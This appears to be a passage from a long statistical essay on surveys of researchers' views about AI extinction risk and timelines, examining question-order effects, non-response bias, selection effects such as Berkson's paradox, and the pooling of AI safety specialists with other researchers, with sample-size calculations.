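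The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising probabilities. People who saw it read that experts give human extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". A reader of the post suggested that this number worked as an anchor. The median answer before the arguments was 11%, so an anchor of 5% would have pulled many people's answers down. If the reader is right, mentioning an earlier survey's 5% in the introduction to a new survey may influence the new answers too. These polls didn't include a timeline question, so they can't show whether context changes the correlation.

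### What AI Impacts and Field could have tested

AI Impacts' surveys ask researchers a series of questions about occupations before asking about full automation of labor (FAOL), but not before asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues list this difference as one possible reason for the gap between the dates researchers forecast for FAOL and HLMI.

The series could also affect correlations. Thinking about surgeons and truck drivers may lead respondents to think about robots and dexterity, which have little to do with extinction. FAOL timelines would then correlate less with risk estimates than HLMI timelines do. An analyst can check this in the 2023 data, where about 815 people answered the broad extinction question and the HLMI question, and about 370 answered the same extinction question and the FAOL version. With samples of that size, an analyst could detect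 a difference between correlations of 0.40 and 0.24. A lower correlation for FAOL wouldn't prove that order was responsible, because the definitions differ too.

The 2023 survey offers a second opportunity to test for order effects. According to the AI Impacts *FAQ*, half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and similar dangers before anything in the survey mentioned extinction. Grace raises this in reply to the suspicion that people dropped out because a survey about doom annoyed them. She doesn't compare the two halves' risk estimates to test whether order mattered.

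Such a comparison would be worth making because it would test whether a question about everyday harms affects the answers that follow, though not whether a timeline question does. If everyday harms make people think of AI as dangerous, the half who saw them first should give higher probabilities to "extremely bad" outcomes. If those harms seem more realistic than extinction, the probabilities should be lower. An analyst could also compare the two halves' correlations among the roughly 1,670 people who gave both an HLMI timeline and an answer about long-run impact, and would have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 0.40 against 0.51.

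The same data may also show whether reading an argument changes later answers about extinction. One survey question explains how AI systems that do research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold, and asks how likely this argument is to be broadly correct. If AI Impacts put this question, like most of the others, to only a random subset of respondents, their later answers could be compared with those of people who never saw the argument.

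The AI Impacts surveys can't test whether the order of the timeline and extinction questions affects answers. Respondents get one of the three extinction questions at the end, so those who gave a timeline always did so first. Many other questions come in between, which makes simple anchoring unlikely, but the considerations that the timeline question brought to mind could last longer.

Order may also have affected a result that Field emphasises, that the least concerned experts knew least about AI safety. His questionnaire first asked people how familiar they were with eight concepts, four of them from AI safety, such as "instrumental convergence" and "coherent extrapolated volition". It then asked them to rate statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". An expert who has just claimed to know the alignment problem well may feel some pressure to take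 it seriously. An expert who has ticked "Never heard of it" several times may decide that the subject can't be very important, or may hesitate to dismiss something he knows nothing about. The first two reactions would strengthen the correlation between familiarity and concern, and the third would weaken it.

Field randomly assigned people to read either one of three texts warning about technology or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. They then rated the nine statements again. In principle, an analyst could use these ratings to test whether reading a warning makes people's opinions correlate more strongly. But with 111 people divided among four texts, each group has only about 28. If the correlation between two statements was 0.30 after one text, it would have to be about 0.80 after another for the analyst to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

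It is still conjecture that asking about AI timelines first changes the correlation between timelines and risk estimates. The evidence that question order can change a correlation comes from research on happiness, and the largest study there failed to confirm it. The AI polls show at most that context changes how high people's risk estimates are.

### An experiment on timelines and risk

Researchers could test for order effects directly by asking everyone for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI and for the probability of extinction through AI, one immediately after the other, with the same wording and format. A random half would answer the timeline question first, and the other half would answer the risk question first. The researchers would then compare the two halves' average answers and the correlation between the answers in each half.

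To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 3 + 2 × (2.8 ÷ difference between the z values)²

Correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 have z values of 0.310 and 0.549. The difference is 0.240, so each group needs about 276 people, or roughly 550 in all. A 90% chance of detecting the difference would take about 740. The required sample grows quickly as the effect shrinks:

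| Difference to detect | Difference in z | People needed in two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 against 0.55, as for dating | 0.46 | 160 |
| 0.3 against 0.5 | 0.24 | 550 |
| 0.3 against 0.4 | 0.11 | 2,400 |
| As small as in the marriage replication | 0.07 | 6,400 |

These are correlations between recorded answers, which random error has already weakened. If the reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, as in the earlier illustration, underlying correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 would appear as 0.16 and 0.27, and the experiment would need about 2,400 people. That is nearly the whole of AI Impacts' 2023 sample. If the recorded correlations were themselves 0.3 and 0.5, AI Impacts could run the experiment on the 800 or so people who get both the HLMI question and the broad extinction question, by randomising the order of the two.

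Two groups may not be enough, however large they are. The dating question can influence the general one much more than the reverse because dating is part of life in general, but neither timelines nor extinction risk is part of the other, so those two questions might influence each other equally. The correlation could then be, for example, 0.5 in both orders when it would have been 0.3 had people answered the questions separately, and the experiment would find no difference. A third group of about 276 people should therefore answer the two questions a week apart. Some of them won't come back, so the researchers would have to invite more than 276 and check that those who return gave the same range of first answers as those who don't. Opinions can also change within a week, especially after AI news, which would lower the third group's correlation regardless of order. Assigning half of that group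 to each order and comparing their average answers with those of the other groups would show whether opinions had changed.

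## Low response rates and who chooses to answer

Most AI researchers invited to take one of these surveys don't reply. If those who reply hold different views from those who don't, the results have non-response bias. Arguments about this bias usually concern the average or median estimate of risk, but it can also create or hide a correlation between beliefs, even when the median is unchanged.

### Response rates

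In 2023, AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question. Grace and colleagues report a rate of 17% for 2022. They also cite an analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate in those surveys was 26%, but the analysis predicts only about 10% for mailings as large as the one in 2023.

The response rate has probably fallen since 2023. For the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses, or 10%. The 2023 rate isn't exactly comparable because it leaves out 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed, and including them would make it 14%. Nearly a quarter of the 2024 replies came from people the team had invited by mistake, which is why the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has a smaller number.

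Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and co-authors had the lowest response rate in the table. That rate comes from the AI Impacts *FAQ*, where Katja Grace uses it to argue that her own survey is better.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | 524 | 20% |
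| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | 327 | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and co-authors, 2025 | About 4,250 | 4% |

### Why a low rate is not the same as bias

The bias in an average depends on two things:

bias = share who did not reply × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

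Suppose 15% of researchers reply to a survey and put the risk of extinction at 16% on average, while the others would have averaged 14%. The survey overstates the average estimate among all the researchers by 1.7 percentage points. In a second survey, 60% reply and also average 16%, but the others would have averaged 6%. That survey overstates the average by 4 points, despite a response rate four times as high.

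Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva's 2008 meta-analysis of 59 studies, *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, found that a survey's response rate was a poor predictor of the size of its bias, and that the bias often varied a great deal between questions in the same survey. The AI Impacts results could therefore be nearly unbiased on when robots will fold laundry but badly biased on extinction, because people's views on extinction are more likely to have affected whether they replied.

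Self-selected groups can hold unusual views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% range among people who came to an event at Harvard. Their question was adapted from one to which AI researchers gave a median answer of 5%. The wording, answer format and date also differed, so self-selection may explain only part of the gap.

Non-response also complicates comparisons between years. The median answer to AI Impacts' broad extinction question doubled to 10% between 2023 and December 2024, while the response rate fell. Opinion may well have shifted, but a change in who responded could also have raised the median. In 2023, 47% of answers were already at 10% or above. If 7% of that year's respondents, all with lower answers, had not taken part, the median would have been 10% without anyone changing their mind.

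### The dispute over AI Impacts

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear existential risk. Some also told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. If many people refuse for Dietterich's reasons, the survey will underrepresent sceptics and overstate how worried the field is.

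Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people, who get less email, and people who are keen to have their voices heard. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish only at those conferences are never invited.

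Grace responds to the charge of bias in the AI Impacts *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most recipients' views on extinction gave them no reason to accept or decline. To attract people with little interest in the subject, AI Impacts sent at least four reminders and offered $50 for completing the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

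Some recipients could still have guessed the survey's topic, because the invitation linked to earlier rounds and named organisations known for their work on AI risk. In 2022, Grace tried out several logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause extinction. Every combination of logos drew replies from 8–9% of recipients before reminders. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment. Even a careful comparison of response rates wouldn't rule out an effect on who replies, because a logo could attract worried people and put off the same number of sceptics.

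Grace next argues that if extinction questions drove people away, many respondents would have quit the 2023 survey on reaching them, but 95% of those who started it finished. She also calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped an extinction question were the least worried people of all. In 2022, when only 73% finished, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5%.

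This is convincing about people who started the survey, but they were a minority. From the counts that Grace and colleagues report, one can follow the 18,459 researchers through each stage:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Never opened the survey | 15,189 |
| Opened it but answered nothing | 492 |
| Answered at least one question but did not finish | 128 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

Grace's worst case covers the 128 people in the third row and those who skipped questions. The 492 people in the second row could matter more. About 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If all 492 would have given less than that, the share would fall to 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. It is very unlikely that all of them would have, because they could see only three pages without answering anything, and only the third page mentions extinction. But we can learn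 little from the high completion rate about the 15,189 people who never looked at the survey. People can also finish a survey without approving of it. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam told Scientific American that he regretted taking part because the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism.

Grace's best argument rests on how much thought respondents had given the subject. Almost anyone who works on existential risk from AI would report "a great deal" of thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines (the survey's example was "This has been a particular interest of mine"), so she treats the 10.3% who chose that answer as a rough upper limit on the share of such people in the sample. Among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment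 was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have thought so little about a topic are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because of it.

Among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", Grace and colleagues found a median of 9%. They also report that 71% of this group gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of people who had thought little. The same appendix lists a median of 5% for those outcomes in both groups, but if 71% of one group answered above 10%, that group's median must also be above 10%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and the published data should show which.

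Grace reports that in 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could say why, and 12 of them used it. Two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace suggests that opinions might account for something like 10% of non-response, though she doubts the share is that high. With only 12 answers, the true share could be anywhere between 2% and 48%. If it is 10%, the headline result would still hold. About 53% of the whole field would put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes at 5% or more, even if everyone who declined because of their opinions would have answered below 5%, assuming the other non-respondents are like the respondents.

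### Differences that AI Impacts measured

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Some kinds of people had replied much less often than others:

| Group | How often they took part | Their answers |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median risk of extinction as academics (5%) |
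| Women | 66% as common | Less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the base rate | 59% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5%, compared with 58% of everyone |
| People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia | 84% of the base rate | HLMI 11 years earlier; median risk of extinction 10%, compared with 5% in North America and Europe |

If citations are a fair measure of seniority, Mitchell was therefore right that senior people reply less often, but their answers are close to everyone else's. Experience makes slightly more difference. Among people with at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. Women made up only about a tenth of both samples, so their absence can't change the totals much. The shortage of people educated in Asia makes the survey's timelines slightly too long and its risk estimates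 slightly too low, which is the opposite of what critics suspect.

An analyst can correct for such differences by weighting, or counting each person from an under-represented group as slightly more than one person. A commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors: six parts in pictures* proposed this and expected mostly small effects. Weighting by region would barely change correlations. People educated in Asia are about 39% of those who gave an HLMI forecast and have a known region, and would be about 46% if they had replied at the base rate. Even if they were half a standard deviation above everyone else on both timelines and risk, the between-group covariance would rise only from 0.059 to 0.062.

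Weighting can correct only for what researchers know about the people who didn't reply. Researchers can look up a non-respondent's gender and citations in public sources, but not whether that person thinks AI will cause a catastrophe.

### How selective replies change a correlation

The same refusals can distort a correlation without much affecting a median. Suppose Grace's 10% of non-respondents, who are 8.5% of everyone contacted, refuse because they think advanced AI is far away and its dangers are overblown. Suppose they score 1.5 standard deviations below everyone else on both short timelines and high risk, and that the two beliefs are unrelated among everyone else. The correlation in the whole field is then 0.15, but the survey finds zero because the people responsible for the correlation aren't in it. The median risk is still at least 5%.

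Stronger selection can create a correlation from nothing. Suppose that in the whole field the beliefs "AI soon" and "AI catastrophic" are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, and score each in standard deviations from its average. Then calculate two numbers for each person. The sum of the scores is high for people who expect AI soon and fear it, and low for people who do neither. The difference, timeline score minus risk score, is high for people who expect AI soon but aren't afraid of it. As long as the two beliefs are equally spread out,

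correlation = (variance of sums − variance of differences) ÷ (variance of sums + variance of differences)

In the whole field both variances are 2, so the correlation is zero.

Now let 15% of people reply, and only those with the highest sums. A person needs a sum of at least 1.47 to be among them. Most respondents are just above that threshold, so the variance of their sums is only 0.39. Their differences are as varied as before, because people's differences have no influence on whether they reply. The correlation among respondents is

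(0.39 − 2) ÷ (0.39 + 2) = −0.67

Someone with an average timeline replies only if their risk score is at least 1.47, but someone with a timeline score of 2 replies even if their risk score is as low as −0.53. The shorter a person's timeline, the less worried they need to be to reply, so short timelines appear to go with low risk scores among respondents. Statisticians call this selection on a common effect, because both beliefs affect whether someone replies. It is also known as Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who pointed out in 1946 that unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients because either disease can put a person in hospital.

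Suppose instead that the 15% who reply are those whose sums are furthest from zero in either direction: the people who are most convinced that AI is near and dangerous, and the people most convinced that it is neither. They have sums above 2.04 or below −2.04. This raises the variance of the sums to 7.43, and the correlation becomes

(7.43 − 2) ÷ (7.43 + 2) = 0.58

A scatter plot of these respondents would also show two groups with an empty band between them. Both parts of the package account would seem true, even though in the field as a whole the beliefs are unrelated and there are no camps.

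This happens only if holding one of the two packages makes people more likely to answer the survey. In this example, someone who expects AI next year and sees no danger in it has strong opinions but a sum near zero, so he doesn't answer. If strong opinions of every kind made people equally likely to answer, he would answer too, and the correlation would remain zero.

Real surveys select people less strictly than these limiting cases do. Many researchers ignore an invitation because they are busy, and many accept because they are curious or want $50. The table adds two milder patterns of selection, also with an overall response rate of about 15%.

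| Who replies | Correlation if the beliefs are unrelated | Correlation if it is 0.40 in the whole field |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally often | 0 | 0.40 |
| Only people with the highest sums | −0.67 | −0.37 |
| 20% of people with above-average sums, 10% of the others | −0.04 | 0.37 |
| Only people with the most extreme sums in either direction | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 23% of people more than one standard deviation from the average sum, 11% of the others | 0.16 | 0.52 |

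If people whose belief scores have an above-average sum are twice as likely to reply, the correlation barely changes, although the average of each belief shifts by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If people with sums at either end of the range are twice as likely to reply, a correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.52. The averages and medians don't change in this second case, so checking the median cannot detect the increase.

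It is unclear which pattern better fits the AI Impacts survey. Refusals like Dietterich's remove people with low sums, and Grace says that AI safety researchers are often enthusiastic about the survey, so their replies add people with high sums. Both effects would make the observed correlation slightly too low. Mitchell suspects that people reply because they want to be heard. If this is true at both ends, the observed correlation would be too high. The vague invitation and the payment should weaken either pattern, so a distortion of 0.1 or 0.2 is much more plausible than one of 0.6.

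Analysts could learn a little more by calculating the correlation separately for respondents who had thought little about the subject. If strong opinions at both ends inflate the correlation in the full sample, it should be lower in this group. But these respondents probably also answer less consistently, and random error would lower their correlation too.

### When respondents hold similar views

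Whether people reply may depend on only one of the two beliefs. If only worried researchers answered a survey about AI, their risk estimates would all be fairly high, and small differences between them would have to do the work that large differences do in the whole field. Statisticians call the resulting loss of correlation range restriction. If the relation between the beliefs is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere,

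observed correlation = u × ρ ÷ √(1 − ρ² + u² × ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation in the whole field, and u is the standard deviation of worry among respondents divided by the standard deviation in the whole field. If only the most worried 15% reply, u is 0.44, and a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.19. If the respondents are instead the 15% with the most extreme views on risk, high and low, u is 1.93, and the same correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.64.

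Unlike selection on both beliefs, selection on one can't create a correlation where none exists, because the formula gives zero whenever ρ is zero. But it can easily make correlations differ between samples. A survey that recruits through AI safety networks may find a weak correlation between timelines and risk because nearly everyone in it is worried, while a survey of the whole field finds a strong one. Collecting more answers from the same networks would not remove this difference.

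An analyst who knew the spread of opinion in the whole field could reverse the formula, but that spread, like the average, is unknown because most people didn't reply. It is better to compare such samples by the slope, which is how much sooner people expect AI, on average, for each extra point of worry. If only worry affects whether people reply, this slope is the same among respondents as in the whole field, however narrow the range of worry. The slope of worry on timelines can still differ between the two groups, so the analyst has to know which belief affects whether people reply.

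### How researchers could measure the bias

Without any new data, an analyst can calculate how wrong a correlation could be. If respondents and non-respondents have the same averages and the same spread on both questions,

overall correlation = share who replied × respondents' correlation + share who did not × non-respondents' correlation

The bounds are narrow when few people drop out of a survey. If 5% of people are missing and the correlation among the rest is 0.40, the overall correlation must be between 0.33 and 0.43, whatever the missing people believe. With a response rate of 15% and the same correlation among respondents, the bounds are −0.79 and 0.91. At that response rate, a correlation of −0.07 among non-respondents would be enough to bring the overall correlation to zero.

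The easiest way to get evidence about non-respondents would be to compare early and late repliers. People who answer only after several reminders would have been non-respondents if the researchers had stopped sooner, so they may resemble those who never answer. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 8–9% of recipients replied to the first email and reminders raised the rate to about 17%, so roughly half of the respondents were late. If the 2023 replies divided in the same way, each half would include about 835 people who answered both the HLMI question and the question about long-run impact, which would give an analyst a good chance of detecting a difference between correlations of 0.40 and 0.28. If the correlation fell with each reminder, it would probably be lower still among people who never replied. A constant correlation would be only weak evidence that non-respondents are similar, since late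 repliers may be busy people who share the early repliers' interest in AI.

Randomised payments give a fairer comparison, because chance decides who gets the better offer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to a random 5% of their addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied substantially more often, so after a few days they offered the money to everyone, including the unpaid group. The same design can measure bias, because money attracts people who don't care enough about the subject to answer for free. A lower correlation in the paid group would suggest that people with strong opinions at both ends inflate it in unpaid surveys. The 2023 groups were too small for this. Each had about 1,000 addresses, so even at a response rate of 15%, only about 90 people per group would have answered both questions.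 Samples that small can reliably detect only a very large difference, such as a correlation of zero in one group and 0.40 in the other.

The most informative method is to recontact people who didn't reply. Researchers could draw a random sample of 400 non-respondents, offer them $200 each and ask only about timelines and risk. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to estimate the remaining bias. If 60% accepted, the researchers would have 240 answers for $48,000, roughly half of what she says AI Impacts spent on payments to respondents. They could then detect a difference between a correlation of 0.40 among about 815 original respondents and 0.21 among the new ones.

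If 60% of the people who ignored $50 accepted $200, the researchers would have answers that represent two thirds of the field instead of 15%. If the correlation were 0.40 among the new respondents too, the worst-case bounds for the whole field would shrink from between −0.79 and 0.91 to between −0.08 and 0.60. Nobody knows whether 60% would accept, and those who refused again might differ from those who accepted.

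## Samples from the AI safety community and the pooling of unlike groups

AI Impacts can calculate a response rate because it starts from a list of published authors. No such list exists for the AI safety community, the people who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Some of them publish at machine-learning conferences, but others post their research on internet forums or draft policy, and no professional body registers them. Researchers can therefore survey only the people they can find, and how they find them affects both the answers and the correlations between them.

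### Why nobody has a list

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research. Its author searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated the staff of each from its website. Two readers disputed the figures for the organisations where they worked. One thought the Center for Human-Compatible AI had about 18 technical staff, not 10. The other thought only perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted at a Cambridge research centre did relevant work. The first reader also pointed out that the estimate leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that.

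Errors in both directions may roughly cancel out in a headcount, but not in a list used for sampling, because anyone missing from the list can't be selected.

One substitute is to start from published papers. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked which of 105 technical research topics deserved more money. They invited people whose papers they had cited as examples of each topic, then added others from further literature searches and experts' recommendations. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one topic. This method provides a response rate, but only for the people the team invited. Safety researchers whose papers the team hadn't cited could be included only through the later searches or an expert's recommendation.

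Another way to sample the community is to let people decide whether they belong to it. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who said they worked on AI safety or ethics. Most came from the attendee database of a conference on safe and ethical AI, and the team looked for more people in under-represented areas when needed. The sample had 32 technical researchers, 26 people who study AI's interaction with society, 25 in governance and 10 in fields such as philosophy. These proportions partly reflect the team's choices, so we can't use them to estimate how large each group is in the community.

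The company AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers for a survey by posting on two forums and donating $40 to charity for each response. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many eligible people saw the posts. Field found most of the safety researchers in his study through the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where he did the research.

### Bensinger's survey of 2021

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recruited respondents through personal contacts. In May 2021 he sent two questions to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two academic centres to pass them on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. About 117 people received the questions. This number is partly a guess, because OpenAI's contact posted the survey in a chat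 channel with 85 members and estimated how many of them worked on those topics.

Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been. The first gave the cause as too little technical research on AI safety, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Among the 44 people who replied, the median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers differed widely, with one person answering about 2% to both questions and another answering 98% and 96%.

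These estimates were much higher than those from a similar survey in August 2020. Its organisers wrote to 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations and received 75 replies. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. If anything, the 2020 question should have drawn higher answers than Bensinger's second one, because it also counted catastrophes from people misusing AI.

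When Bensinger published his results, he and one of the earlier survey's organisers discussed possible explanations for the gap, including differences in who had replied. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. Those five gave a mean of 80% on the second question. Without them, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%, so they account for roughly 5 of the 17 points between the two surveys' means. Some of the 17 people who named no employer may also work at MIRI, but excluding them as well still gives a mean of 28%. OpenAI staff, whom only Bensinger surveyed, can't explain the gap either, because those who replied averaged 21% and so lowered his mean.

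Respondents may also have known what Bensinger thought. He decided to run the survey after a public forum debate in which he claimed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% to a risk much like the one in his first question. People who followed the debate could have anchored on his view, or felt more comfortable giving a high number to someone they knew was worried. If this happened, his prediction still failed, since only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) answered above 10%.

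The answer formats differed too. Bensinger let people write any probability, whereas the earlier survey had them choose from 33 options. Fourteen of these were below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list leads respondents to think low answers are normal. AI Impacts' polls of the public partly support him, because people gave lower probabilities when they chose from buttons that included low ranges.

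These differences weren't randomly assigned, so we can't say how much each contributed. But the variation between employers matters for any correlation, because even a sample of only safety researchers mixes unlike groups, with MIRI staff averaging 80% and OpenAI staff 21%.

### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, surveyed people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard about a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the audience's estimates of the risk before and after an hour of talk, discussion and questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

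The median makes the rise look larger than it was because it could only move by a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Some of those who moved up may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though they answered anonymously.

Several differences between the surveys may help explain why these figures are so far above the 5% median among AI authors in 2023:

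| | AI authors | Harvard audience |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in the question | None | Assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" |
| Answer format | Any probability | Seven ranges, with 40–60% in the middle |
| Who answered | Researchers who replied to an email | People who chose to attend the event; 8 of 89 were faculty or academic researchers |
| Date | Autumn 2023 | March 2026 |

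The added condition probably matters a lot. Someone who expects governments to step in before a disaster has to ignore that expectation when answering the Harvard question. The ranges may also have raised the answers, because a person with no clear opinion could pick the middle one, labeled "roughly a coin flip".

Another question indicates more clearly how unusual the audience was. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024 and 70% of American voters in 2023. Those polls used the same wording, so wording can't explain the gaps, though opinion may have shifted since then.

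The audience also didn't show the link that Field found between familiarity with AI safety and concern, since familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with risk estimates before the talk. People who know little about AI risk and don't worry about it have little reason to attend a talk on it, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than newcomers in general. After the event, the correlation was −0.25, because newcomers had raised their estimates more than people who already knew the arguments.

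### How pooling creates a correlation

Mixing safety researchers with other AI researchers can create a correlation through the between-group part of the covariance. With two groups of any size, the difference between them contributes

share × (1 − share) × (gap on X ÷ SD of X) × (gap on Y ÷ SD of Y)

to the correlation. "Share" is the fraction of the sample in one of the groups, and SD is the standard deviation in the whole sample.

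Field gives the figures needed to calculate this for his survey. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of his respondents. Agreement with each statement runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Gap | SD, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 | 1.32 |

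If everyone outside AI safety answered like the academics, the contribution is

0.093 × 0.907 × (1.70 ÷ 1.19) × (1.64 ÷ 1.32) ≈ 0.15

The simplification does not change the result here, because Field's overall averages imply that people outside AI safety averaged 3.29 and 2.91 on the two statements.

A contribution of 0.15 is substantial, because Field's diagram of connected beliefs, part of his evidence that experts fall into two clusters, includes correlations of 0.25 and above. If the correlation between these two statements were 0.25, the average correlation within the groups would be only about 0.12, and if it were 0.50, the average within the groups would be about 0.41. Field reports average answers separately for each profession, which he hoped would reduce the effect of self-selection, but a correlation across the whole sample still includes the differences between professions.

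Very few safety researchers rated Field's statements. All nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh, as they would be if seven people had answered. In that case, at least five of the seven strongly disagreed that we can always turn AIs off, since an average of 1.29 allows at most two other answers. Most of Field's safety researchers had been through the same fellowship, ERA:AI, where they may have read the same material and discussed it with each other. The fellowship could therefore explain part of the gap between them and the academics, and a different seven safety researchers might have produced a smaller gap.

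### The share of safety researchers

The correlation between the two beliefs depends on how many safety specialists researchers recruit, which they often decide for practical reasons, such as which mailing list they can use. In the following illustration, the averages of two groups are 1.5 within-group standard deviations apart on both beliefs.

| Safety researchers in the sample | Correlation if it is zero inside both groups | If it is 0.30 inside both | If it is −0.30 inside both |
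|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Two teams could survey the same two communities with the same questions and get correlations of 0.17 and 0.36 only because one team found more safety researchers. If the beliefs are negatively related within each group, the share of safety researchers in the sample also determines whether the pooled correlation is positive or negative. The effect of pooling shrinks as that share rises above 50%, so a sample with 90% safety researchers gives the same correlation as one with 10%.

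The right share is hard to determine. The estimated 600 technical safety workers amount to about 3% of the 18,459 AI authors whom AI Impacts could reach in 2023. This is only a rough guide, because many safety workers and many AI researchers don't publish at the venues the survey covered. At a 3% share, the gaps in Field's data would add about 0.06 to the correlation instead of 0.15.

An analyst can weight the two groups to match any chosen share, which makes surveys that recruited differently comparable. But weighting can't make up for a group's small size. If seven people represent all safety researchers, the estimate of researchers' views is as uncertain after weighting as before.

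### Two correlations for two questions

Safety researchers hold different views from most other AI researchers, so analysts shouldn't always treat the part of the pooled correlation that comes from differences between the groups as an error to remove. Suppose a conference organiser learns that a speaker thinks we can always turn AIs off, and wants to guess whether the speaker also thinks the risks are overstated. If the organiser doesn't know the speaker's profession, the pooled correlation is the right guide, provided the sample has about the same proportion of safety researchers as the conference.

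If the organiser already knows that the speaker is an academic, the correlation among academics is the better guide. It is also more relevant to whether one belief leads people to the other, because academics with similar training and reading are easier to compare.

Even so, the within-group correlation can understate how closely two beliefs are connected, because people choose their profession partly for their beliefs. Suppose the beliefs that AI will come soon and that it is dangerous have a correlation of 0.40 among all AI researchers, and that the tenth with the highest combined strength of the two beliefs go into AI safety. The average correlation within the groups is then only about 0.21. In this example, working in AI safety did not cause anyone's beliefs. The correlation is lower because the analyst has grouped researchers by a career choice that resulted from their beliefs.

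Removing the group difference makes more sense if people adopt both beliefs from their colleagues after they join. Some people probably do, and others probably join because they already hold the beliefs. A survey that asks only about present views can't separate these two cases. A researcher could survey students and see which ones later go into AI safety, or ask people already in the field what they believed before they entered it, though their memories may be unreliable.

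### One community on its own

Surveying only the safety community avoids pooling unlike groups, but range restriction can hide a correlation that exists in the wider population. People who think advanced AI is a century away have little reason to work on AI safety, so few of them appear in the sample.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk work asked attendees for a timeline and a risk estimate. The correlation between shorter timelines and higher risk estimates was 0.25 among the 59 people who let the organisers share their answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.48, so the direction is not quite certain.

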